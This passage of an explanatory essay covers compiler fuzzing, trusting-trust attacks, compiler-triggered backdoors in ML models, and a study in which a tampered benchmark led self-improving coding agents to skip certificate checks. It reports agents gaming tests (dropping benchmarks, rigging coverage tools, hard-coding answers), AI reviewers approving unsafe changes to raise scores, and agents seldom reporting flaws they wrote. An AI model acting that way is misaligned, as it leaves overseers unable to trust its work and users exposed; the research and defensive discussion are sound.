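Going by Codex's summaries, ten of the 11 bugs concerned the width or sign of whole numbers. The simplest involves the constant `-8u`. The `u` makes the number unsigned, so it cannot be negative. A 32-bit unsigned number runs from 0 to 4,294,967,295, and going below 0 wraps round to the top, so `-8u` is 2^32 − 8, or 4,294,967,288. The same 32 bits represent −8 if the number is signed, so the compiler has to keep track of the type. When Claude's compiler worked out constants in advance, it could treat `-8u` as a signed −8.

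| Expression | Correct result | Result if `-8u` becomes −8 |
|---|---|---|
| `-8u + 10` | 2 | 2 |
| `-8u / 2` | 2,147,483,644 | −4, which as an unsigned number is 4,294,967,292 |
| `-8u > 100` | True | False |

The mistake affects division and comparison but not addition, subtraction or multiplication, so a lot of ordinary code would never reveal it. A similar mistake with a variable would make a payment gate with correct source code approve a request for $4,294,967,288, because the gate would read the amount as −8, which is below the limit.

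Regehr says these are mostly the mistakes of somebody who wrote a C compiler without reading the standard closely. He does not think his group ever found one like them in GCC, where fuzzers mainly find faults in the optimiser. He did not check whether Codex's fixes were good beyond passing the tests. One attempted fix went badly wrong after he gave Codex a poorly shrunk program that contained undefined behaviour, but he noticed and discarded the fix.

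The number of bugs is uncertain. Eleven have published fixes, but *Zero-Degree-of-Freedom LLM Coding using Executable Oracles* (Regehr, 2026), an essay from later the same month, mentions "34 nasty miscompilation bugs" without explaining the difference. Further testing may have found more, or some fixes may have repaired several bugs at once.

Older production compilers offer a rough comparison. Yang and colleagues ran a million Csmith programs through 10 versions of LLVM and 11 of GCC. LLVM 2.4 had the highest wrong-code rate, 7.5%, about half that of Claude's compiler in the first Csmith test. Four versions later, LLVM's rate was 0.0002%.

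### Test oracles and how agents game them

Lattner (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*, reviews the compiler more favourably. He built the C compiler Clang on top of LLVM, and he calls this project a milestone because the agents kept a whole system coherent rather than just writing isolated functions. The compiler looks to him like a "competent textbook implementation" of the kind a strong undergraduate team might produce. He mainly criticises several design choices that served to pass tests, and he concludes that the compiler would not generalise well beyond its test suite.

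Regehr's experiment, two weeks later, counts against that prediction. If the agents had built the compiler around its tests, 11 fixes should not have been enough to get it through 400,000 unfamiliar programs. Regehr says the result could easily have gone the other way.

Lattner also believes that Claude effectively translated large parts of LLVM and GCC into Rust, but Shape of Code searched elsewhere for some of the comments in the compiler's source code and found no matches. Whether Claude translated GCC's code matters to anyone who wants to use this compiler as an independent check on GCC.

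Regehr concludes that an agent free to do some part of a job badly cannot be trusted to do it well, so people should remove that freedom with executable test oracles. Single test cases are weak oracles, even in large numbers. A generator such as Csmith is much stronger because it does the job of a vast collection of tests. He argues that Claude's compiler would not have had its miscompilation bugs if the agents had been running both fuzzers all along, which is plausible given how quickly Codex removed those bugs.

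Regehr extends the argument to speed, though he admits this part is speculation. Carlini had assigned one agent to make the compiler's output efficient, but the compiler's elaborate optimisation code made very little difference. Regehr would have given the agents a count of the instructions each compiled program executes, with GCC's unoptimised output as the baseline.

Agents can also game an oracle. Regehr has seen them leave out inconvenient benchmarks, rig the tool that measures how much code the tests cover, and hard-code the answers to particular tests. One remedy is to use two oracles, chosen so that cheating on one means failing the other. His group works on functions that help a compiler predict which bits of a result are certain. Such a function must be sound, meaning it never calls a bit certain when it is not, and should be precise, meaning it identifies as many certain bits as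 it can. An agent could pass a soundness test alone by never calling any bit certain, or a precision test alone by calling every bit certain. When Codex had to satisfy both, it produced better functions than any Regehr had seen in LLVM or in his group's earlier work.

Security patches show what happens with weaker tests. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D*, Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the security company 1Password had two leading models of mid-2026 repair six serious vulnerabilities in real software. They counted a patch as successful only if it blocked every known attack and broke nothing else. The models often closed only some of the attack routes, or added a check that passed the tests but left the cause in place.

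An agent that is not cheating may still drift towards the bugs that are easiest to detect. *XLA from the Trenches* (2026) describes tests of XLA, a production compiler for machine-learning programs. Agents were very good at finding and fixing its bugs, but when left alone they pursued crashes and neglected wrong results that raised no error. Comparing results also produced far more false alarms than real bugs at first, partly because correct floating-point calculations can differ slightly when the order of the additions changes. The engineers found that even a 5% false-alarm rate made developers ignore the alerts.

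Fresh random tests can help show whether an agent has gamed the old ones. Rinard (2026), in *Automated Testing and Repair for Verified Compilers Generated by a Coding Agent*, tested Axon, a compiler that a coding agent had written with only a small set of benchmarks to guide it. Of 8,200 random assembly programs, 82% hit a defect in parts of Axon that no proof covered. After five repairs, the next 4,600 random programs ran without a fault. The repairs and a last search for more defects cost about $19 in total. Rinard concludes that the high failure rate came from a few isolated mistakes and not from gaming the benchmarks, since a compiler fitted to them would have kept failing in new ways.

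Regehr knows of no good oracle for some qualities, including software architecture, ease of maintenance, needless complexity, and the polish of a graphical interface. An agent once gave him an elaborate scheme for coordinating threads in a program that has only one, and no automatic check would have caught it. Fuzzers are a partial oracle for security, since they find many flaws but may miss problems such as misuse of a cryptography library. In March Regehr advised against using model-written code in security-critical software in the near future.

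Models have improved much since then, but better models do not by themselves supply an oracle. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (December 2026) notes that software that breaks its own implicit rules rarely triggers the failures that automatic tools detect. The company tried four ways of having models look for such bugs and found that the simplest worked best. A model's opinion that some behaviour is wrong is useful, but somebody still has to check it.

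### What 200,000 clean tests establish

Suppose a compiler miscompiles a fraction p of the programs that a generator writes. The chance that n independent programs all come out right is (1 − p)^n. To find the largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean run, set this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. After 200,000 tests with no failures, the failure rate is below 1.5 in 100,000 with 95% confidence. This bound applies separately to Csmith's programs and to YARPGen's.

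That is far better than 14% and 5%, but the bound is still more than seven times the rate of two in a million that Yang and colleagues measured for LLVM in 2011. Lowering the bound to that rate would take 1.5 million clean tests.

The formula also requires fresh programs, ones that were not used to repair the compiler. *Persistent recursive worlds enable autonomous software evolution* (Huang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes another C compiler that agents wrote from scratch, for $44.38 in model fees. Of 100 Csmith programs, it at first passed 61, miscompiled six and could not compile 29, while the other four timed out. After repairs, it passed 93 of the same 100, and the other seven also timed out when Clang compiled them. The repairs therefore worked, and a later check showed that they had survived further changes to the code. The result gives no bound on the failure rate for new programs,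 because the agents had already repaired the compiler's failures on these 100. Even 93 passes on fresh programs would only put the failure rate below about 3%.

A bound applies only to the kind of program that the generator produces. The 2011 version of Csmith generated no strings, floating-point numbers, recursion or function pointers, and the version of YARPGen that Regehr used generates no function calls within its test code. So 200,000 clean tests put no limit on errors in how the compiler handles features that neither tool generates. Both tools also generate only valid programs, so they could not have revealed that Claude's compiler accepts invalid ones.

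Livinskii and colleagues warn that a test-program generator eventually stops finding bugs because it keeps generating similar programs, even if bugs remain in the compiler. After Csmith had nearly stopped finding bugs in GCC and LLVM, YARPGen found 83 new ones in GCC and 62 in LLVM. The same three researchers later built a generator for loops, described in *Fuzzing Loop Optimizations in Compilers* (2023). Compilers also change, so the RISE project runs both Csmith and YARPGen on GCC continuously.

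Some bugs are also far rarer than others. Livinskii and colleagues typically saw one bug in 1% of tests, another in 0.01% and another in 0.0001%. The table shows the expected result of running 200,000 tests for each of these bugs, and for a fault that only one value of a 64-bit number triggers.

| Chance that one test triggers the fault | Expected hits in 200,000 tests | Chance that the run finds it |
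|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 2,000 | Practically certain |
| 1 in 10,000 | 20 | Practically certain |
| 1 in a million | 0.2 | 18% |
| 1 in 2^64 | 0.00000000000001 | About 1 in 92 trillion |

The last row assumes that each test tries one random 64-bit value. If each tried 1,000 values, the chance would still be about 1 in 92 billion. YARPGen picks small numbers and numbers near the limits of a type more often, because accidental bugs are common there. It would therefore soon find a fault triggered by the largest signed number, but it has no such advantage in finding one triggered by an arbitrary value.

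This rarity makes an accidental bug less worrying, because ordinary users are also unlikely to hit the one bad value. But an attacker with a backdoor knows the value and can supply it at any time.

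## Backdoors that are absent from the source code

Testing has almost no chance of finding a backdoor that waits for one 64-bit value, but if the backdoor is in the source code, someone who reads the right lines can find it. An attacker can avoid this by leaving the source clean and altering only the binary, but recompiling the program then removes the backdoor. The trusting-trust attack overcomes this problem.

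### How a backdoor survives recompilation

In *Multics Security Evaluation Vulnerability Analysis*, US Air Force officers Karger and Schell (1974) reported on their attempts to break into Multics, an operating system that the Air Force was considering for classified work. They planted a small backdoor in the binary of one Multics routine. It opened protected memory to any program that supplied a 72-bit password, which would take about 150,000 years to guess at a billion tries a second. They first put the backdoor in a routine that the maintainers were about to change and recompile, which would have erased it, so they moved it to another routine.

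A backdoor planted through a compiler would be more durable. Most of Multics' privileged core was in PL/1, and so was the PL/1 compiler. A tampered compiler could detect that it was compiling part of the core and add a backdoor to the resulting binary. It could also tamper with each new version of itself, so the backdoor would survive a complete recompilation of the system. Karger and Schell put the cost at perhaps five times that of their simpler attacks, and thought a foreign agent would consider even several hundred times as much trivial. They added that an assembler would work as well as a compiler.

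The report did not describe building such a compiler. Multicians, a website on the system's history, notes that the report gave the idea only "a few lines". In *Thirty Years Later* (Karger and Schell, 2002), the two officers considered it far more important to have shown that malicious software could subvert a system's protection than to have found any single flaw.

### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, who co-created Unix, built the attack and made it famous in his Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984). He credits the idea to an Air Force report on Multics that he could no longer trace. He explains the attack in three steps.

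He begins with the fact that a binary can contain information that is no longer in its source. In C, programmers write `\v` for a vertical tab, a control character whose number is 11. To add `\v` to a C compiler written in C, a developer first defines it as 11 in the compiler's source and builds a new compiler. That compiler can process `\v`, so the developer can then replace the 11 in the source with `\v`. This circular definition works because the number 11, now only in the binary, is passed on to each new compiler by the one that builds it.

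A compiler can also change what another program does. Thompson's compiler looked for the source of `login`, the Unix program that checks passwords, and produced a binary that accepted an additional password known to him. The code that did this was still in the compiler's source, and Thompson writes that even "the most casual perusal" of it would have raised suspicions.

Last, Thompson made the compiler alter its own successor. He added a second pattern that matched the compiler's source, and made the compiler insert both alterations whenever it found that pattern. He built this version once, installed the binary, and removed the alterations from the source.

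| Stage | Compiler source | Compiler binary | `login` built with that binary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the attack | Clean | Clean | Clean |
| The attacker builds the altered source | Altered | Backdoored | Backdoored |
| The attacker restores the source | Clean | Backdoored | Backdoored |
| Anyone rebuilds the compiler with that binary | Clean | Backdoored | Backdoored |

Thompson carried out the attack at Bell Labs, where he worked. According to *Trusting Trust*, a set of notes on the lecture, a bug in the backdoor led to its discovery. Each time the compiler compiled itself, its binary grew by one byte. Someone in another department noticed, debugged the compiler and rebuilt it from assembly language, which accidentally removed the backdoor. The software engineer Russ Cox published Thompson's program with annotations in 2023.

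Thompson's moral was "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself." Having a model write a new compiler does not avoid this problem. Claude's C compiler is written in Rust, so an existing Rust compiler had to compile it, and the Linux demonstration also relied on GCC's assembler and linker. A backdoor in any of those tools' binaries could have ended up in the resulting Linux build.

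### A tampered strip in NixOS

*Trusting-Trust Attack against an Entire Linux Distribution through Binary Manipulation* (Malka, Sharma and colleagues, July 2026) demonstrates the attack using GNU strip, which removes symbols and other unneeded information from finished binaries and never handles source code. NixOS, a Linux-based operating system, runs strip on nearly every program it builds.

The version of NixOS in the experiment was built from a bootstrap seed of about 20 ready-made programs, including a C compiler and strip. The build process uses them to compile new versions from source in stages until the finished system no longer refers to the seed. Malka and colleagues assume that an attacker can replace one program in the seed but cannot change any source code or build instructions. For example, the attacker might break into the machine that publishes the seed or persuade the maintainers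 to accept a new seed.

The tampered strip adds a small piece of code to each binary it processes, and that code runs before the real program whenever someone starts it. In this experiment the code only printed a fixed message, but it could have stolen passwords. When a new strip is compiled from clean source, the tampered strip processes that binary too, and so infects it. The NixOS build compiles strip from source twice, and the infection survived both times.

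The researchers then built a graphical installer for NixOS, and every package compiled. Of the 3,791 programs they could run from the command line, 3,790 printed the message. The exception was Firefox, whose build instructions turn strip off. All the functional tests passed, including one that installs the operating system from scratch.

Thompson's backdoored C compiler affects only programs written in C, but this attack also infected programs written in Rust, Go, Python and Lua. The Rust compiler's checks, which were the reason for porting Bun, offer no protection because strip alters the binary after the compiler has finished.

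Thompson's compiler also had to recognise its own source, so the backdoor could disappear if developers changed that source enough. A complete rewrite by a model would probably have removed it. A tampered `strip` does not depend on the source, so it would infect the rewritten compiler like any other tool.

The researchers considered nearly 40 tools that NixOS calls during a build to see which could infect their own successors. In addition to strip, a tool called patchelf, which adjusts finished binaries, meets all their conditions. The ordinary commands for copying and installing files plausibly do too, since they handle new copies of themselves. The trusted computing base of an executor can therefore include the program that copied it into place.

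#### Objections to the demonstration

Malka and colleagues contribute a working example of the attack, with measurements, in a real operating system. Their paper presents its main result as a correction to the common view that only compilers can carry it, but earlier writers had already named other programs. Karger and Schell named the assembler ten years before Thompson, who said he could have picked "any program-handling program", such as an assembler or a loader. The paper also cites a 2004 talk that extended the idea to other build tools.

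A more serious objection is that the attack starts with a tampered binary already in the seed. The experiment shows how far one bad file can spread, but not how easily an attacker could put it there. One reader pointed out online that NixOS had already replaced its seed for ordinary PCs with a 181-byte one by the time the paper appeared, which is far too small to contain strip. The older kind of seed was still in use for some other processors.

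The researchers did not test any defences. They argue that diverse double-compiling and reproducible builds would both miss the attack, because the same tampered `strip` would be used in both builds being compared. That holds only if the person checking uses the same `strip` for both builds. They accept that a bootstrap from a tiny seed would remove the infection if it also rebuilt tools like `strip` from source. Janneke (2023), a developer of the Guix system, calls trusting trust "only a symptom of an incomplete or missing bootstrap story" in *The Full-Source Bootstrap*.

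The prototype is easy to spot because it prints a message and infects nearly everything. The researchers designed it this way to measure its reach. A real attacker could have the code only infect the next strip until it reached one chosen program, perhaps years later.

### Models that change when a compiler optimises them

Neural networks also go through compilers, which rearrange a model's calculations to make them run faster on particular hardware. These compilers can be malicious in the way Thompson described. *ML models must also think about trusting trust*, a Light Blue Touchpaper post by security researchers at Cambridge, describes a tampered compiler that detects what sort of model it is compiling, such as an image or text model, and inserts a suitable backdoor.

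A compiler that contains no malicious code can also make a backdoor appear. Computers round the results of calculations with fractions, so the order of the steps can affect the answer. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, adding 4 to 1,000 gives 1,004, which rounds back to 1,000, so adding 4 twice changes nothing. If the computer adds the two 4s first, it gets 1,008, which rounds to 1,010. Real computers keep more digits, but rounding has the same effect.

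*Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2025) measured this effect in three widely used compilers. Compilation changed the models' numerical outputs by between a trillionth and a millionth in every set-up. The models' final decisions on 100 sampled inputs stayed the same, which helps explain why developers treat a compiled model as equivalent to the original.

An attacker can prepare a model so that these tiny differences determine its answer, as Chen and colleagues did with six models. The attacker's trigger had no effect before compilation, and four backdoor detectors found nothing. After compilation, the trigger worked every time, while the answers to ordinary inputs stayed the same. The compilers were official and unmodified, so comparing them with clean copies would not have exposed the attack.

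The researchers also examined 100 of the most popular models on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. In 31 of them, they found inputs whose answers changed when the model was compiled. The search began with inputs for which the model's two best answers were almost tied, where a very small numerical change can change the result. The researchers call the inputs they found "natural triggers", but calling them backdoors overstates the finding because nobody planted them.

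*Trusted Weights, Treacherous Optimizations* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) extended the deliberate attack to language models in May. In its scenario, an attacker publishes a model, which a developer tests without compilation and then compiles for speed. The researchers altered four small open models with one to three billion parameters. The tasks included choosing tool calls for an agent and answering medical questions. With the main compiler setting, the attack succeeded about 90% of the time on average, and accuracy on ordinary inputs did not fall. Without compilation, the models answered about 93% of the triggered inputs correctly.

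These models are tiny by current standards. The trigger that works on any input is also a pattern of numbers inside the model, not text, so an outsider who can only type messages might be unable to supply it. Another version of the attack needs no trigger but affects only inputs the attacker chose in advance.

A developer who tests a model uncompiled and deploys it compiled has not tested the program that users will run. Wang and colleagues recommend comparing the compiled model's output with that of the tested configuration. If the model only proposes actions, a sound deterministic gate would still refuse the forbidden ones. Using a second model to judge the proposals gives less protection, because compilation could change the judge's behaviour as well.

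### Which attacks have happened

The attacks on NixOS and on neural networks are research demonstrations. Thompson's compiler ran inside Bell Labs, and according to second-hand reports, a copy reached the technology company BBN, where somebody used the backdoor at least once. There is no confirmed public case of criminals or spies using a build tool that reinserts its backdoor when people rebuild it from clean source.

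This is weak evidence that nobody has tried, since the attack leaves no trace in the code that people normally inspect. But attackers have also had easier options. Malka and colleagues discuss three real attacks on software distribution: SolarWinds, XZ Utils and Shai-Hulud. Two earlier cases, Induc and XcodeGhost, came closer to Thompson's idea because they tampered with developers' tools.

| Attack | What the attackers did | How it differs from a trusting-trust attack |
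|---|---|---|
| Induc, 2009 | A virus altered a library of the Delphi programming language, so every program built on an infected machine carried the virus | A clean copy of the library would remove it |
| XcodeGhost, 2015 | Altered copies of Apple's development tools put malicious code into over 4,000 apps | The altered tools did not infect new versions of the tools |
| SolarWinds, 2020 | A program on the build machine swapped a source file while the compiler was running | The compiler itself stayed clean |
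| XZ Utils, 2024 | The release's build scripts activated code hidden among the project's supporting files | The backdoor did not insert itself into later versions |
| Shai-Hulud, 2025 | A worm stole developers' credentials and published infected versions of their packages | The malicious code was in readable source, and a rebuild from clean source removed it |

Induc probably spread for at least a year before anyone noticed, even though it could not survive a clean rebuild. In SolarWinds and XZ Utils, the attackers interfered with the build so that reviewers reading the normal source would miss the malicious code.

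### A million lines that nobody reads

Thompson made his compiler reinsert the backdoor because people might read the compiler's source. If nobody reads the source, an attacker can skip that work and put the backdoor in the source itself.

A reviewer who read 300 lines an hour for eight hours a day would need about 420 working days to read the million lines of the Bun port once. At its peak, Claude wrote the code 260 times as fast as this reviewer could read it. Other instances of Claude reviewed the code, so probably no person has read most of it.

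In a project like this, source code has a role similar to that of the binary in Thompson's day. People write and read the instructions for the model, and the model turns them into code that few people look at. Thompson had to hide his backdoor in a binary because people could find it by reading the source, and that protection is already weak here.

This makes an attack easier. Karger and Schell thought a compiler backdoor required detailed knowledge of the compiler's design, and the attacker must also get a tampered binary into official use. A backdoor in unread source requires only that one harmful change be accepted among thousands. Rebuilding everything with trusted tools does not help, because a correct compiler will compile a backdoor that is in the source. The 1974 report warned that regular recompilation could help an attacker who had also changed the source.

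A backdoor in source code that nobody has read is still much easier to investigate later than one that exists only in the binary. Its lines stay in the project's history, along with the date and the account that added them. Thompson's method left no such record in the source. Automatic tools can search the code for suspicious patterns, and models can read a million lines far faster than a person can.

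Anthropic's automated reviewer caught about a third of the bugs in a retrospective test, and those bugs were honest mistakes. A model reading code could catch a smaller share of backdoors, because attackers design them with reviewers in mind.

In 2003, somebody slipped two lines into a copy of the Linux kernel's source. The lines appeared to check whether a program had administrator rights, but because an equals sign was missing, they granted those rights instead. A reviewer who spotted the missing sign could easily have taken it for a typing error. Such a flaw would be even easier to dismiss in model-written code that already contains many small mistakes, like the errors with signed numbers in Claude's C compiler.

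## Flaws that come from the model that writes the code

Suppose the payment gate fetches each account's limit from the bank's server instead of using a fixed limit. The server proves its identity with a certificate. If the gate's code skips the certificate check, anyone who can intercept the connection can pose as the bank and send any limit they choose, and the gate will apply it deterministically.

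If a model wrote this code, there are three possible reasons the check is missing. The model may have made an ordinary error, perhaps because it learned from many programs that skip the check. An outsider may have manipulated the model's training, or the material it read while working, so that it would leave the check out. Or the model may have an unintended tendency to drop checks that get in the way of a task. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses similar categories. According to *Anthropic Risk Report* by the blogger thezvi, the company calls misalignment "engineered" if somebody caused it on purpose, for instance with poisoned data, and "naturally emerging" if nobody did, and it does not count honest mistakes as misalignment.

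The faulty line looks the same in all three cases, but the repair differs. Correcting the line is enough to fix an isolated error. A manipulated model, or one with a harmful tendency, may write the same flaw into its next program, and a reviewer that runs on the same model may approve both programs.

### How often model-written code is insecure

Veracode, which sells code-checking tools, has tested more than 100 models over four years. On average, 56% of their solutions passed its security checks, and Veracode's *2026 GenAI Code Security Report* (2026) finds no improvement over that time. In the latest round, Veracode gave 80 tasks to 11 new models. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did best with 68%, and six of the 11 scored between 50% and 53%.

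Pass rates varied widely around the average, depending on the type of flaw. According to eSecurity Planet's *Veracode Finds AI-Generated Code Still Struggles With Security*, models passed about 83% of the tests for SQL injection, in which an attacker inserts commands into a database query. They passed only about 12% of the tests for log injection, in which an attacker forges entries in a program's log. An executor with that flaw could make the right decisions and still keep a false record of them. The audit log is one of the five parts that Bhattarai and Vu want people to be able to trust.

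Veracode has a commercial interest in high failure rates. Its rates also apply only to prompts without security guidance, according to its *Spring 2026 GenAI Code Security Update* (2026). OpenAI has released stronger models since GPT-5.5.

Other tests give quite different rates. *Security of LLM-generated Code* (2026) reports flaws in at least 73% of programs written by seven AI tools, but the tools included Claude 3 and GPT-4o, which were already old when the study came out in May. GPT-4o was also one of the two detectors, so some of the flaws may be false alarms. Human programmers write insecure code too, so a comparison with them is more useful. *LLMs + Security = Trouble* (2026) cites recent studies in which model-written code had more security problems than human-written code. In C, models often left out the data-size checks that prevent memory errors.

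### Agents copy the flaws around them

Many of these tests give a model a small, isolated task, but an agent that maintains an executor works inside a large existing program and reads the code around its task. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) measured how much the surrounding code matters in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*.

The researchers chose 20 places in five real C and C++ projects where a memory error had once existed, removed the code there, and had agents write it again. The agents did the same task in two versions of each project. Similar code elsewhere in the project contained the necessary safety check in one version but not in the other. The researchers then built the program and ran an input known to trigger the old error. Each agent made 100 attempts per version, five at each place.

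OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a version that built and withstood the input in 91% of attempts when the surrounding code was safe, and in 42% when it was unsafe. The gap averaged 35 percentage points across five agents, and the smallest was 25. The agents included Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, which are much newer than the models in most such studies. The success rates themselves are not typical of everyday programming, because the researchers picked places where someone had already made a mistake.

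Adding a general security reminder raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rates to 100% and 68%. Telling it to follow the project's existing style widened the gap between the two rates to 55 points. A translation follows existing code even more closely, and the agents that ported Bun copied an off-by-one error from the Zig original.

The effect was much smaller when the agent did not need to read the flawed code. In 96 tasks that involved writing a new web application, insecure applications in neighbouring folders lowered the share of correct and secure results by 3.4 percentage points on average.

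When the researchers asked three of the agents to review the flawed code they had just written, the agents found the error in about 70% of cases. They rarely mentioned it without being asked. Claude Opus 5.5 raised the problem in 12% of its closing messages and GPT-6 Astra in none. This is good evidence for a separate review step like the one Sumner used for Bun. However, the researchers asked only about code they knew to be flawed, so the results don't show how often the agents would report errors in correct code.

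Sun and colleagues expect a vicious circle in which each copied flaw becomes an example for the next. They tested only one step, so this is a prediction. They did not study deliberate attacks, but point out that an attacker could exploit this copying by planting one bad example.

### Three agents and a tampered benchmark

In *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (September 2026), Franziska Roesner and Tadayoshi Kohno tested a related kind of deliberate attack in coding agents that rewrite themselves. Such an agent attempts a set of programming tasks (a benchmark), examines the record of what went wrong, and changes its own instructions or tools to score better next time. Each round produces a new generation of the agent, but the language model inside it stays the same.

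The researchers played an attacker who controls only the benchmark, not the agent or the model. Somebody could gain that control by publishing a benchmark that others use. The researchers tried to make later generations write insecure code on ordinary tasks unrelated to the benchmark.

They tried this on three published research systems. The Darwin Gödel Machine writes new tools for itself, including tools that produce ready-made code. The Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) and Hyperagents, a successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, mostly changed the written instructions for their coding component. In the main experiment, the tampered benchmark encouraged the agents to skip the certificate check. Control runs used a closely matched clean benchmark.

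Each evolved agent then solved 10 ordinary tasks three times. The tasks involved fetching data from public websites with valid certificates, so there was no reason to skip the check.

| System | Model inside it | Generations | Insecure solutions after tampered runs | Insecure solutions after clean runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 12 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
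| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 12 | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 12 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 | No run reported |
| SICA | Qwen3.5-397B | 4 | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 30 of 30 (one run) | No run reported |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 5 | 30 of 30, 30 of 30 | 0 of 30, 0 of 30 |

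Seven of the 11 tampered runs produced an agent that skipped the check every time, and none of the eight clean runs did. The clean runs rule out the simplest alternative explanation, that these models write such code anyway.

The habit also carried over to tasks where the connection was a minor detail, such as installing a software package or looking up a city's coordinates. The contaminated agents skipped the check in 10 to 15 of 15 solutions, while the original agents never skipped it.

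### Where the attack failed

The results for the Darwin Gödel Machine come with a large caveat, because Roesner and Kohno changed its standard prompt to get them. That prompt asks for improvements that would help with any task and discourages narrow ones. In preliminary experiments, the agent never built the kind of tool that the attack requires. The researchers therefore removed some of that guidance and encouraged the agent to write reusable code for recurring problems. They stress that an attacker who controls only the benchmark could not have made these changes. The experiment shows what could happen to a similar system with a less careful prompt. The standard prompt's protection was accidental, since its designers had wanted to keep the agent from over-specialising.

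SICA and Hyperagents needed no such help. The researchers kept both systems' standard prompts and changed Hyperagents only to close a leak that had let the agent find the benchmark's answers in the project's history.

The results also depended on the model. Inside the Darwin Gödel Machine, gpt-oss-120b built a tool that skipped the check by default in one of its two runs, but never used the tool on the test tasks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined to make skipping the check the default there, but it skipped the check in every solution inside SICA and Hyperagents. A model can therefore resist the attack in one agent and fail to resist it in another, although the experiments do not isolate which difference between the systems was responsible.

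Many other attempts failed. Roesner and Kohno began with five kinds of flaw and dropped three after preliminary tests. In two of those tests, the model wrote the flaw on its own in most of the clean tasks, so an attacker had nothing to add.

The flaw closest to the gate's exempt account was a backdoor, a hidden branch that hands over every record when a request contains a certain word. It reached the full experiment, but only one of nine runs produced an agent that wrote it on ordinary tasks, in 12 of 30 solutions. That run used the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, and a repeat with the same set-up did not reproduce the result. The agents tended to treat the backdoor as specific to the tasks they had seen. Skipping a certificate check, a familiar shortcut that programmers sometimes have good reason to take, spread much more easily.

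Two further flaws gave partial results in a single run on each system. One was skipping the signature check on login tokens, which would let an attacker forge them. The evolved agents did this in 43 of 48 solutions on the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 15 of 48 on SICA and 35 of 48 on Hyperagents. The other was an unsafe way of reading configuration files. It appeared in all 30 solutions from the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, while SICA used a less dangerous variant in 9 of 30 and Hyperagents in 23 of 30.

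All of this work involved research systems that, as far as the researchers know, nobody uses to write production software. The strongest model, Sonnet 4.5, is from late 2025. It is also unclear whether the attack would work if the tampered tasks were a small part of a large, otherwise untampered benchmark.

### What removed the contamination

Roesner and Kohno also took one contaminated agent from each system and let it keep improving itself, in four different ways. The Darwin Gödel Machine ran for about ten more generations, SICA for four and Hyperagents for five. The table shows how many of 30 solutions were insecure afterwards.

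| Benchmark for the further generations | Darwin Gödel Machine, changed prompt | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tampered one, as a control | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| The clean one | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| A general security benchmark with a certificate task added | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| One designed to penalise this flaw | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark had almost no effect because an agent that skips the check still fetches the right data from an honest website, so skipping it didn't lower the agent's score. The general security benchmark's failure is more worrying, since a careful developer might well choose one. Its added task did not mention the type of connection, so it often failed to trigger the flaw and put little pressure on the agent to correct it.

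The only benchmark that worked well was made by people who already knew about the flaw, and even then the clean-up was mostly partial. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction, but SICA kept a version that applied only to certain tasks, and the Darwin Gödel Machine kept its unsafe tool alongside a new safe one. A developer who suspects contamination could go back to the original agent, which wrote safe code in these tests, but would lose whatever later versions had learned.

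Review by other models did not reliably stop the attack either. In SICA, three language-model reviewers with different prompts examine each proposed change. In the Qwen runs, all three supported making the unsafe behaviour "universal and unconditional" because it improved the score. Their objections were about complexity and testing. In the Sonnet run, the part of SICA that proposes changes called the behaviour a "security anti-pattern" and suggested softening it. The reviewers only asked for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed in.

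The researchers then added a fourth reviewer dedicated to security. In the first generation it approved the change on the grounds that the agent would otherwise fail the benchmark, and half of the agent's later solutions were insecure. In the next generation it required the agent to keep the check, and all the solutions were secure. This was a single experiment, but it suggests that a security reviewer should have a veto that does not depend on benchmark scores. Ordinary tools that scan code for known flaws would also have caught the problem easily, because the agents' code explicitly switched off the check.

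Putting the word "secure" in a task's name helped in some cases, but a contaminated Hyperagents still skipped the check in a function named `secure_fetch`.

### How this differs from Thompson's compiler

The paper's title invites a comparison with Thompson, whose compiler added its backdoor every time it compiled `login`. Roesner and Kohno's attack is less reliable because it depends on what the agent decides to change about itself and on whether the model then follows the new instruction. In many of the main runs, the model almost always followed the instruction once the agent had adopted it, so most of the uncertainty was about whether the agent would adopt it.

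The contamination is also in readable text, either an English instruction or a tool's source code, whereas Thompson's backdoor was in a binary whose source was clean. The insecure programs that result have readable source too. Someone can find the contamination by opening the right file, but only if people read the files an agent writes for itself.

Thompson's compiler also put the backdoor back when someone rebuilt the compiler from clean source. Roesner and Kohno showed a much weaker kind of persistence. Their agents kept a bad instruction because nothing pushed them to remove it, and there is no sign that an agent would restore one that a person had deleted.

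However, this attack is far easier to start than Thompson's, which required installing a tampered binary. The attacker only has to get somebody to use a benchmark.

### Models trained to write insecure code

An attacker who can influence a model's training can make the model write flawed code. Schneier (2025), in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*, reported on BadSeek, an openly available model that its maker trained over a weekend to insert backdoors into some of the code it writes. Schneier (2024), in *Subverting LLM Coders*, covered an attack on the data that companies use to adapt code-completion models to their own needs. The attack's designers disguised the resulting flaws so that strong vulnerability detectors would miss them.

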